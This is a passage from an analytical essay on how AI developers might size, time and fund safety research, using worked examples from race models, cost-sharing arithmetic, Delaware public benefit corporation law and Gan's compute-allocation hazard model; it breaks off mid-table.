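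Outside researchers could carry on the agenda if they could buy access to models as good as the developers' own. They can do this today for a lot of research. It would work less well if developers kept their best models for internal use, or if progress became so fast that a model three months behind was far weaker. Outsiders would also have much less compute. A team can improve the odds that its agenda is carried out by publishing it and by getting executives to fund a small trial in which current AI agents do part of the work.

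### Moving resources when a threshold is crossed

A developer could agree in advance to move people and chips into safety research once AI reaches a certain level. Fist and colleagues propose a version of this for the whole industry. It builds on a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues suggest that pacing should mean identifying which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and setting thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and talent into safety research, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

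Starting the research only when a company crosses a set threshold keeps much of the appeal of waiting, because nobody has to give up resources until the danger looks real. Companies can also reassign chips quickly. At OpenAI, new security rules freed up Astra's chips within a week. But if a company takes two months to notice that it has crossed the threshold, one month to decide what to do, three months to build the teams and a year to do the research, it needs a threshold that it will cross at least 18 months before success. An earlier threshold will also produce more false alarms.

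The next table compares four plans for a $100 million project when p is 20 percent. I assume that AI crosses the early threshold in 40 percent of futures, including all those in which the developer succeeds, and crosses the late threshold only if the developer is about to succeed. In the second plan, the developer spends $10 million now on the slowest preparation and the other $90 million at the early threshold. The last two columns show each plan's value after costs.

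| Plan | Ready if the developer succeeds | Average spending | If V is $10 billion | If V is $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start everything now | 100% | $100 million | $1,900 million | $20 million |
| Prepare now, finish at the early threshold | 100% | $46 million | $1,954 million | $74 million |
| Wait for the early threshold | 90% | $40 million | $1,760 million | $68 million |
| Wait for the late threshold | 40% | $20 million | $780 million | $28 million |

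Starting now is better than waiting for either threshold if the project is very valuable, but it's the worst of the four options if the project is less valuable. Preparing now is best in both cases, but only because I've assumed that spending $10 million always makes the research ready. If preparation raised the chance of being ready to only 95 percent, starting everything now would be better for the $10 billion project.

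Fist and colleagues list 23 preparations for their proposal, most of which would be useful even if the danger never arrived. They want AI companies to disclose how much of their research AI does and how they divide their compute. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main centre for testing AI, to have at least $84 million a year and to write guidelines for managing rapid progress. They also want technology that lets outsiders verify what a data centre is doing. They think the US government doesn't yet have the institutions to carry out the proposal.

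A plan to pay early works only if the money is available in time. COVAX budgeted $7 billion for vaccine manufacturing and market preparation and needed $6.4 billion of it before the end of 2020, but it missed that target, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID-19*.

A single developer can prepare on a smaller scale. It can choose the measure and the threshold, keep a list of projects ready to start, and train people from other teams to join them. It can also run a drill to see how long the move takes. The measure should come from someone who doesn't run the capability teams, because those teams would lose chips if the company announced it had crossed the threshold.

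## Should a developer count benefits that rivals receive?

When each developer counts only what safety research would be worth if that developer won the race, the result can be wasteful. Several developers may do the same work in secret, or all of them may turn it down.

Suppose one of five developers will be the first to build transformative AI, and each has a 20 percent chance. A piece of research costs 1 unit of money and is worth 4 to a winner who has it. Each developer expects to gain 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, which is less than the cost, so none of them funds it. But if all five shared one result, the winner would certainly have it, so together they are passing up a benefit of 4 for a cost of 1.

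If the research is worth 6, each of the five developers expects to gain 1.2, and all of them fund it. They spend 5 in total on the same work, and four of the five copies turn out to be useless.

Sharing the cost solves both problems. If all five developers split it, each pays 0.2, far less than it expects to gain. Not all of them have to join. When the research is worth 4, two developers can pay half each and each come out 0.3 ahead, even if the other three get the result for nothing.

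Publishing without sharing the cost helps less. When the research is worth 4, a developer that pays for it and publishes still loses 0.2, so nobody does it. When it's worth 6, a developer that pays gains 0.2, but one that waits for another to pay and publish gains 1.2. If the five decide at the same time, without talking to each other, and all reason alike, each has only about a 4.5 percent chance of funding the research, which leaves an 80 percent chance that nobody does.

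| Arrangement | Total gain if worth 4 | Total gain if worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone and keeps its result secret | 0 | 1 |
| Each decides alone and publishes its result | 0 | 1 on average |
| All five share the cost and the result | 3 | 5 |

A promise to publish therefore works best if developers also agree who will do what. Even if one company only announced that it had started a project, the others would know that they needn't repeat it.

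### What if the developer cares about the outcome whoever wins?

Let w be how much a developer values the benefit when a rival wins, compared with the same benefit when it wins itself. If it publishes, the research is worth this much to it:

pV + (1 − p)wV

If p is 0.2 and V is 4, the research is worth 0.8 + 3.2w. A developer that cares equally about both cases has a w of 1, so it values the research at the full 4. But any w above about 0.06 justifies the cost of 1.

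Even a selfish developer may pass that test, because an AI disaster at a rival could destroy both developers. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, w is 1 minus enmity, so only teams with enmity above 0.94 would refuse.

Caring about rivals' outcomes can also make research less valuable to a developer. If another company is certain to do the same work and publish it, repeating it adds nothing, however much is at stake. A developer that cares about the outcome should look for work that nobody else will do.

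When a developer's own chance of success is lower, a larger share of the value comes from rivals. At p = 2 percent, 98 percent of the benefit in the example comes from cases where somebody else wins. A company that is far behind should therefore favour research that the leaders could use.

### Which results can a rival use?

The calculation so far assumes that a published result works as well for a rival as for its inventor. If only a fraction t of the benefit transfers, the rivals' part of the value becomes (1 − p)wtV. At t = 10 percent, the research in the example is justified only if w is above about 62 percent.

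Theoretical results that apply to many kinds of AI system transfer best between developers. Tests for dangerous abilities and evidence that a safety method fails may also transfer. A fix for one model's unwanted behavior may be of little use elsewhere. A map of one model's internals probably won't fit another model, although the technique for making the map might work on both. Companies have the least commercial reason to fund the results that transfer best, because they keep the smallest share of the benefit.

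A developer can easily overestimate how well a method will work for its rivals. The best method that Anthropic's AI agents found in April 2026 made no significant difference when the company tried it with its real training systems. If a method can fail to transfer within one company, a developer shouldn't assume that it will work at another. Testing a method on several model families before publishing would give a better estimate.

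### Why might a developer keep a result to itself?

A safety method can be a competitive advantage. Suppose winning is worth 50 to a developer, and a secret method would attract enough customers to raise its chance of winning, p, from 20 to 22 percent. The research is then worth 0.22 × 4 plus 0.02 × 50, or 1.88, so even a selfish developer would fund it. A developer would publish the method only if it valued a rival's benefit at more than about a third of its own. A rule requiring publication would remove the advantage and cut the research's value to a selfish developer back to 0.8, so that developer might not do the research unless somebody shared the cost.

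Some safety results also make AI more capable. For example, a better way to supervise a model's work may make the model more useful and help every company that reads about it develop AI faster. Gan notes in the paper on dividing a laboratory's compute that it is hard to tell safety research from capabilities research.

Whether faster rivals are a problem depends partly on what they publish in return. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. They take 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. Each races because it gets all the advantage from its own speed and bears only part of the added danger. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace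 of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it also reaches foreign rivals. A company that published everything while the others kept their secrets would have no protection against rivals getting ahead.

Even a warning with no technical details can help a rival. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Software maintainers learned that they had flaws to fix, and competitors learned that Anthropic had a model that could find them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

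*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. If it publishes, a rival sees the warning, guesses how advanced the laboratory is, and decides whether to speed up. An advanced laboratory has more to lose if the rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often. The rival knows this, so it is less sure that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory.

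The next table applies Ding's formulas to invented numbers. Of the laboratories that find a danger, 60 percent are advanced. If a rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1. The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The rival finds it worth speeding up if there is at least a 40 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced.

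| | Benefit of warning is 2.3 | Benefit of warning is 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 8% | 16% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 18% | 36% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 100% |
| Dangers that lead to both a warning and a speed-up | 6% | 24% |

Doubling the benefit, perhaps with a subsidy, doubles the number of warnings but quadruples the number that set off a chase. Advanced laboratories send 40 percent of the warnings in both columns, so an official who looked only at who sent them would see no change.

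Laboratories can still have good reason to issue warnings. Ding shows that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would warn only if the protection outweighed the danger from a faster rival. A subsidy weakens that reasoning because the laboratory may then warn for the money. Ding also finds that a confidential channel can make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning, since some advanced laboratories would use the channel instead of warning publicly.

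There is less evidence about how real companies react. Ding points out that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI has reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours that others had made a breakthrough. This shows that a developer can move resources quickly when it thinks somebody else is ahead, although the rumours were about mathematics and not a safety warning.

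### What do models of the race imply for safety spending?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so the industry spends less on safety. A small safety budget may therefore reflect how many rivals a company has, even if its managers believe the danger is serious.

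Once the market passes a critical size, firms in the model keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well try to win. This could help explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending heavily to build it.

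In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make the race safer if there are only a few firms, because each can put more into safety as well as speed, but it can make the race more dangerous if there are many firms.

One firm's safety spending may also influence its rivals. In the model, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its rivals slow down too. That would be an extra benefit of safety research, but only if rivals can see and believe the commitment. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow only part of the way when one laboratory adopts the slower pace, and with a different kind of prize they might not slow at all. By that reasoning, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

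In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. When the leading system is more advanced than safety knowledge can handle, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time.

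Firms can *race*, which means always going at full speed, or *pace*, which means keeping the leading system level with safety knowledge. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own system improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is constant whenever the leading system is too advanced, the results are:

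- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and racing can't.

The table uses α = 2 and β = 1, as Fudenberg and Koh do in their illustrations, with invented values for the hazard.

| Speed of safety progress | Chance of disaster in each period of racing | What can last |
|---|---|---|
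| Half of full speed | 45% | Racing or pacing |
| Three quarters of full speed | 45% | Pacing |
| Half of full speed | 33% | Racing |
| Three quarters of full speed | 33% | Racing or pacing |

Two kinds of safety research can have opposite effects. Research that speeds up safety knowledge makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. Racing becomes more attractive, however, if research only reduces the chance of disaster when firms go too far. If the firms in the top row were pacing, they faced no risk, and lowering the hazard to the third row's level would lead them to race, with a 33 percent chance of disaster in each period. If they were already racing, the same research would help by reducing that chance from 45 to 33 percent.

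Neither firm in the model can change the rate of progress, so the model can't show how much either would spend on safety. But both would benefit from faster safety progress, so each has a reason to let the other pay for it, as in the five-developer example.

Secrecy also makes holding back harder. A firm can gain a lasting lead by breaking the arrangement if it can build a stronger model internally before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar problem in how firms choose when to stop development for good. If they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs.

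This seems to conflict with Ding's result, in which news of progress encourages a rival to speed up, but the effect of openness about internal models depends on whether the firms are already holding back together. If they are, each can check that the other is keeping to the arrangement. Otherwise, a rival may only learn that it is behind. A developer might therefore give outside evaluators access to its internal models before it tells competitors about them.

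### Can safety research do harm by making people bolder?

Developers with better safety methods may build or launch more dangerous systems, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Regulators may also approve a system they would otherwise have blocked. The research then makes it less dangerous to build or launch a given system, but encourages people to build and launch more such systems.

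If research cuts the danger per unit of an activity by a fraction s, and people respond by doing more of it, total risk stays the same when the activity grows by a fraction s/(1 − s). An increase of about 11 percent in activity cancels a 10 percent cut in danger, and a doubling cancels a 50 percent cut. If activity grows by more than this, the research is harmful on balance unless the extra activity brings benefits that are worth the risk.

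The control project from earlier raises the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. Suppose it lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 20 to 19 percent, with $1 trillion at stake.

| Increase in risky activity | Final risk | V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | $10 billion |
| 2.6% | 19.5% | $5 billion |
| 5.3% | 20% | 0 |
| 10% | 20.9% | −$9 billion |

A small reaction can cancel the gain here because the gain is a small part of the risk. A developer that ignores any reaction when estimating V could badly overvalue the research.

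The reaction may also be all or nothing. Suppose a careful developer will launch a system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10 percent. Its current system carries a 15 percent risk, so it waits. New research lowers the risk to 9 percent, so the developer launches. If nobody else would have launched, the research has raised the risk from zero to 9 percent. But if a less careful rival was certain to launch at 15 percent, and the careful developer's launch prevents that, the research has lowered the risk from 15 to 9 percent. Leaving aside the system's benefits, the research reduces risk if the rival had more than a 60 percent chance (9/15) of launching.

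That assumes the research works as well as the developer thinks. If the true risk after the research is 12 percent, the chance that the rival would have launched has to be above 80 percent. If the research only makes the system look safer, it can't reduce the risk. The most dangerous methods are therefore those that fix visible problems in today's models but leave a hidden problem in stronger ones.

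Other research tends to make people more cautious. A good test might reveal that a system is more dangerous than its developer believed, but its value depends on somebody being willing and able to act on that result. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research consists of this kind of risk evaluation, which is far less useful if developers can't hold back when it finds a problem. It also argues that racing leaves developers less time to use each generation of AI for safety research before a stronger one replaces it.

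There is little direct evidence of how strongly developers would react to lower risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players seemed to make fewer unsafe choices when their private risk was highest, but the difference could be due to chance. Their opponents' behaviour had a much clearer effect, with players more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players in a simplified game may not behave like executives at an AI company, but the result suggests that rivals' behaviour may matter more than a modest change in risk.

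The objection is a good reason to include people's reactions in V, and sometimes to choose a different project, but not to stop safety research altogether, because developers that are going to launch anyway will do less harm with better methods. A developer can also limit its own reaction by deciding in advance to accept less risk as its methods improve. In the launch example, a limit that fell from 10 to 5 percent would have kept the system off the market until the risk fell further.

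### What may a public benefit corporation do?

Directors who want to fund research that mostly helps rivals need to know whether the law allows it. In the earlier example, the research costs 1 and is worth 4 to the winner. A company that funds it alone and publishes it loses 0.2 on average, while other developers gain 3.2.

Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, would find it hard to justify funding research solely because it benefits others. The judge in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) explains that directors may consider other people's interests only when doing so serves shareholders. They could still join a cost-sharing deal, because paying 0.2 for an expected 0.8 benefits shareholders. They could also argue that the research would prevent a disaster that would ruin their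 own company.

Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, have more freedom, because the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require them to balance profit against other interests, including the company's stated public benefit. If that benefit is the safe development of AI, they can count the research's benefits to the world when a rival wins.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations in July 2026. MPower Financing, one such corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed money. A committee of its directors approved a deal that would raise two lenders' combined stake from about 25 to nearly 85 percent, and other shareholders sued. The court dismissed the case because the law protects a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment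 would approve".

In their analysis of the ruling, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the lawyers Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) conclude that boards that meet these conditions and have a rational purpose should have significant protection. A board that studied a safety method, considered what publication would cost shareholders and then published it would probably qualify for that protection. But the shareholders in the MPower case complained mainly about how the committee searched for a better deal, so no court has yet tested a decision to help a competitor.

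The same protection covers a board that refuses. After considering the matter properly, it could decide that the company needs the money to keep competing, or that publication would help a reckless rival. Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, $2 million is about a millionth of the company. Many investors could meet that threshold, but they would still have to show that the directors' decision fell outside the protection.

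The law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and the facts about how well it has done. The board chooses the objectives and standards. It could include how much of its safety research the company published and whether anyone outside the company managed to use it. The company's founding documents could also require it to make the report public.

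## How large a share should be set aside, and taken from where?

Delaware law lets a public benefit corporation spend money on safety that its shareholders might prefer to keep, but it doesn't set an amount. A board that wants to fund research that pays off only if the company succeeds must still choose a share of the budget and decide who gives it up.

Suppose a company has a fixed research budget and faces two possible futures, one in which it succeeds and one in which it doesn't. Some of the research helps only in the first. Some helps only in the second, such as a long study of weaknesses in today's models, which the company would have retired if it had built something far stronger. None of it changes p, the chance of success. (Capability research does change p, so the company has to budget for it separately.)

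Assume *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. Let x be the share of the budget that goes to success-dependent research. Let A and B be the stakes with and without success, where "stakes" means how much a given percentage increase in research is worth in that future. The expected value is:

pA ln(x) + (1 − p)B ln(1 − x)

At the best split, the company can't gain by moving a dollar in either direction, so pA/x = (1 − p)B/(1 − x). Solving for x gives:

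x = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

Each future's share of the budget should therefore be proportional to its probability times its stakes. Suppose the company's probability of success, p, is 0.2, and the stakes are 10 if it succeeds and 1 if it doesn't. The products are 2 and 0.8, so success-dependent research should get 2/2.8, or 71 percent, of the budget. A company that multiplies by p twice would get 0.4 instead of 2 and give this research only 0.4/1.2, or 33 percent.

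With the 33 percent split that results from that mistake, the company would need a budget about 35 percent larger to do as much good. Smaller errors matter much less. An even split would require about 10 percent more money, and a 60 percent share only 3 percent more. A board therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of p, as long as it counts p only once.

The answer also depends on how fast returns diminish.

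| How benefit grows with spending | Correct share | Share if p counts twice |
|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 100% | 0% |
| With the square root | 86% | 20% |
| Logarithmically | 71% | 33% |
| More slowly still (as −1/spending) | 61% | 41% |

If returns don't diminish, the company should put everything into the better bet. The faster they diminish, the closer the split gets to even. Gan derives a rule like the second row's for a laboratory's compute. With square-root returns, each use gets a share proportional to the square of its value, so three uses with values of 2, 1 and 1 get four sixths, one sixth and one sixth. The lower rows probably suit a small field better, because a team that can't hire good people quickly will soon run out of useful ways to spend money.

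### What if some research helps either way?

Much safety research is useful whether or not the company succeeds, and this can change the right share more than p does. Suppose the company can also fund general work, such as monitoring tools, that does 60 percent as much good per dollar in each future as research designed for that future. With the same p, stakes and logarithmic returns, the best plan gives 71 percent of the budget to general work, 29 percent to research that helps only if the company succeeds, and nothing to research that helps only if it doesn't.

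The company is as well prepared for success as before, since 0.29 + 0.6 × 0.71 is still about 0.71. It is also better prepared for the other future, which gets the equivalent of 43 percent of the budget, up from 29 percent.

General work should get funding only if it is more than half as good as specialised research, because a dollar spent on it then does more across two futures than a specialised dollar does in one. If it is more than about 71 percent as good, it should get the whole budget. A low share for success-dependent research can therefore be sensible.

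A manager who wants to fund product work can also easily justify cutting specialised research by claiming that product work will be 60 percent as useful after success. If the true figure is 20 percent, the budget will provide the equivalent of only 43 percent of its value after success, instead of the 71 percent it should. Before cutting specialised research, the company should ask people outside the product teams to estimate how much of the general work would still be useful for far stronger systems.

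### Three ways to manage the money

The simplest way to set resources aside is a *reserved share*, a part of the budget or compute that managers can't move to other uses. It should be a share of what the company has each quarter. OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team, by contrast, covered only compute the company had already secured.

A reserved share protects research from sudden product emergencies, but it can become outdated. If p falls from 20 to 5 percent, the correct share in the logarithmic example falls from 71 to 34 percent. Keeping it at 71 percent would do as much harm as losing about a quarter of the budget. A yearly review could catch a change that large without making the research team justify its chip allocation every three months.

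Another method is to fund a project in stages and stop if the results are bad. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out when stopping makes sense. In their model, a company pays for one stage at a time and learns more about the project's final benefit as it goes. It gets that benefit only if it finishes the project, but it can stop at any point and lose no more than it has already spent.

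They assume that the possible benefits follow a bell curve, whose spread shrinks in proportion to the cost still to come. Let C be the expected remaining cost, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit. The company should continue if:

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

Here Y follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and the right side is the average of all values of Y that are at least μ. The next table applies the rule to a project with $100 million left to spend.

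| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| Zero | $100 million |
| $50 million | $79 million |
| $100 million | $30 million |
| $125 million | About zero |
| $200 million | −$104 million |

In the third row, a company that always finished the project would lose up to $70 million on average. The project is still worth continuing, because the company will finish it only if the news is good. In the last row, even a project with a negative expected benefit is worth exploring.

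The threshold falls as the work goes on. If the standard deviation always equals the remaining cost, a project with $20 million of cost remaining needs an expected benefit of only $6 million. Reviewers who compare the benefit with the project's total cost, including money already spent, will cancel too many projects that are nearly finished.

When the rule is applied to success-dependent research, the expected benefit should already include p, and the standard deviation should include only uncertainty that the work itself will resolve. That mostly excludes uncertainty about whether the company will win a race, because a laboratory experiment usually reveals little about it. A bell curve is also a poor fit for research that will probably be worthless but might be worth billions.

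The company should therefore agree on stopping points before the work starts. It might decide to end a project if a supervision method fails on two successive generations of models. A shortage of chips for a product launch wouldn't count as a reason to end it.

A company can also fund several approaches to the same problem in parallel. Suppose each approach takes three years, costs $30 million and has a 30 percent chance of working. One working method would be worth $1 billion after success, or $200 million today with p at 20 percent and no discounting. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the results are:

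| Approaches at once | Chance that at least one works | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $30 million |
| 2 | 51% | $42 million |
| 3 | 66% | $41 million |
| 4 | 76% | $32 million |

Trying the approaches one at a time is cheaper, because the company can stop when one works. With six years, it could try two in turn for an expected gain of $51 million, and with nine years, three for $66 million. With only three years, it can try just one that way, for an expected gain of $30 million, so it does better to run two at once. Short timelines are therefore a reason to fund more approaches in parallel.

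The approaches also have to be different. If two would fail for the same reason, the second costs $30 million and adds no benefit, which reduces the expected gain to zero.

When there is time to try approaches in turn, the one with the highest expected profit isn't always the best to try first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) ranks options by a *reservation price*. For a project that either works or doesn't, this is the payoff from success, minus the project's cost divided by its chance of success. The company should try options in order from the highest reservation price to the lowest, and stop once it has a result worth more than the reservation price of every remaining option.

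Say a safe approach costs $15 million and has a 60 percent chance of producing a method worth $100 million. A long shot costs $18 million and has a 20 percent chance of producing one worth $240 million. The company needs only the better method. The safe approach has the higher expected profit, $45 million against $30 million, but the lower reservation price, $75 million against $150 million. Trying the long shot first gains $66 million on average, compared with $63 million for the other order, because the company doesn't have to pay for the safe approach if the long shot works.

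A company can combine all three methods. It can use a reserved share to set the total and stopping points to decide which of several parallel projects keep their funding. Money from a cancelled project should stay in the reserve. Otherwise, managers who want the project's chips will have a reason to cancel good research.

### Spending safety compute early

The portfolio rule covers a single decision, but a developer close to success would have to keep dividing its compute as its models improved. Gan's model follows one laboratory from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, the same stretch as in the three-laboratory race described earlier. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the laboratory's compute doubles every six months.

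At the start, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The model then calculates the *hazard*, the monthly rate at which people irreversibly lose control of AI if they haven't already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of that capability in use for a month. The second term is the danger of training a more capable one, so it depends on how fast capability is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

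When safety research gets 5 percent of compute, a month of it removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra compute has diminishing returns. Raising the share to about 15 percent speeds up learning by only 36 percent, partly because half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute.

The laboratory also faces two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might catch up, and customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. In the model, that value grows with the square root of customers' compute, so their share of compute can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent for the whole period. The table shows what the laboratory can achieve if all the extra compute comes from customers.

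| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Early safety research does more good because it protects against all the later hazard. It also takes less from customers, who have less compute and weaker models to give up at that point. Changing the share just once gets most of the benefit, so a company wouldn't need a complicated schedule.

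"Early" can be misleading, because capability rises slowly at first, then very quickly. Under Gan's formulas, the one-change plan keeps safety at 25.8 percent for about 12 of the 18 months. It then cuts safety back to 5 percent, even though three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in roughly the last three months.

Cutting safety research just before the most dangerous months makes sense only if methods developed on weaker AI systems still work on stronger ones. It also relies on the model's assumption that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for regulating American developers, favours gaining extra time late, on the grounds that the risk is higher then and smarter AI can help with the research.

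*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests part of this disagreement by considering a 12-month pause in capability research. If safety research stays equally productive and its results last, the best time to pause is at the start. If it becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time is month 9. Even then, pausing immediately would cut the chance of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for pausing in month 9. A developer that doesn't know which case it is in therefore loses little by starting early.

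### Customers or capability research?

Under the constant-share plan in the table, a unit of safety compute reduces the hazard by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research, which creates the danger, than if it comes from customers. Taking compute from capability research slows the rise in capability, so researchers have more time to learn before each new level.

But slower progress also makes customers wait longer for better models. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Customers may also wait longer for more compute, because a laboratory that has finished its capability research can give them the chips it was using.

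Gan therefore compares the sources by how much hazard each removes per unit of lost service. The result depends on how much of the company's compute can serve customers afterwards.

| Customers' share of compute afterwards | Hazard removed if customers pay | Hazard removed if capability research pays | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

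The break-even share is 63.5 percent. If customers could use more than that, finishing late would harm them a lot, so they should give up the compute. If data centres built for training turned out to be poor at serving customers, a delay would do less harm, and capability research should give up compute too.

Other assumptions can reverse the result. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, the extra safety compute should come from capability research no matter how much compute customers could use later, because losing a percentage point slows research less when its share is larger. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending doesn't serve paying customers. But not all of that 73 percent is research, so the research share might be below 64 percent.

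The better source also depends on the amount of safety research. Once customers have lost about 30 percent of their services, taking more would hurt them so much that it is better to take from capability research in both rows of the table. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, it would be better to take from customers in both rows, because slowing capability research would mostly prolong people's exposure to dangerous models.

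How to value customer services may be the least certain input. Gan chose the square root rather than estimating it. If extra compute lost its value to customers faster, with a fourth root instead, the share set aside should come from capability research in every case.

A company could also take compute from capability research and customer services at once. In the companion paper, Gan considers a laboratory that stops both completely and puts all its compute into safety. Because its compute keeps growing, the laboratory can later make the same capability progress it would have made at full speed, using a smaller share. After a year's wait, capability research would need only 12.5 percent of compute instead of 50.

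Of the versions that keep the hazard under Gan's monthly limit, the one that loses customers the least service requires a wait of 7.5 months and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 4.1 percent of five years' services, about eleven times what they lose under the 11.5 percent limit. They also lose about half of the first two years' services. Few companies would survive cutting services that much unless their rivals did the same.

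### When safety research also speeds up capability

Choosing a share in advance is harder when safety research also makes AI more capable, which Gan calls a *capability spillover*. Gan tests 13 sets of assumptions about safety research and looks for one constant split of compute that works reasonably well for all of them. In the ten sets without spillovers, that split leaves the chance of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of the chance under the best constant split for those assumptions.

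The result is much worse if each unit of safety compute also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. The gap can then reach 5.9 points under the 11.5 percent limit. Spillovers bring customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lose. A company that knew this could do more safety research within the same limit, but one that didn't know would do too little. In this exercise, learning whether spillovers exist is worth more than learning whether safety research is unusually weak.

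### How far can a company rely on these numbers?

These figures all come from a scenario. The 75 percent is from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offers its numbers "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain about them. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match another figure in that example, in which a strict safety regime cuts the risk to about 40 percent. Gan adds the assumption that this regime is a 12-month pause. If the pause cut the risk to 30 or 50 percent instead, the best twelve-stage plan would leave a risk of 43 or 58 percent, respectively.

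The starting risk matters much less for choosing a plan than the assumption that the danger ends. If the starting risk is 10 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage plan leaves about a 5 percent risk, and the break-even share for customers doesn't change. But if the danger continues at full strength after AI outperforms top experts, the constant plan that Gan chose for all 13 cases leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

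The model also requires the laboratory to reach the end of the period, so it effectively sets p to 1. That is reasonable for a company that has already automated software engineering, because it begins the extra safety research only when success is close. If a company adopted the 25.8 percent share today, its customers would lose services whether or not it ever got close to success. With p at 20 percent, the plan's 23-point reduction in risk would be worth less than 5 points on average.

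### Proposals for a minimum share

Two public proposals would set aside a larger share for safety than developers seem to spend now. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which they describe as comparable to spending on capabilities. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require developers to use at least 25 percent of their compute for published safety research and 70 percent for outside customers, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

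The two proposals measure different things, so the next table converts both to shares of a laboratory's total compute. We assume that the laboratory, like Gan's, uses 55 percent of its compute for research and divides its money in the same way. The last column uses Gan's assumption about diminishing returns.

| Rule | Safety's share of all compute | Speed of safety learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting split | 5% | 1.00 |
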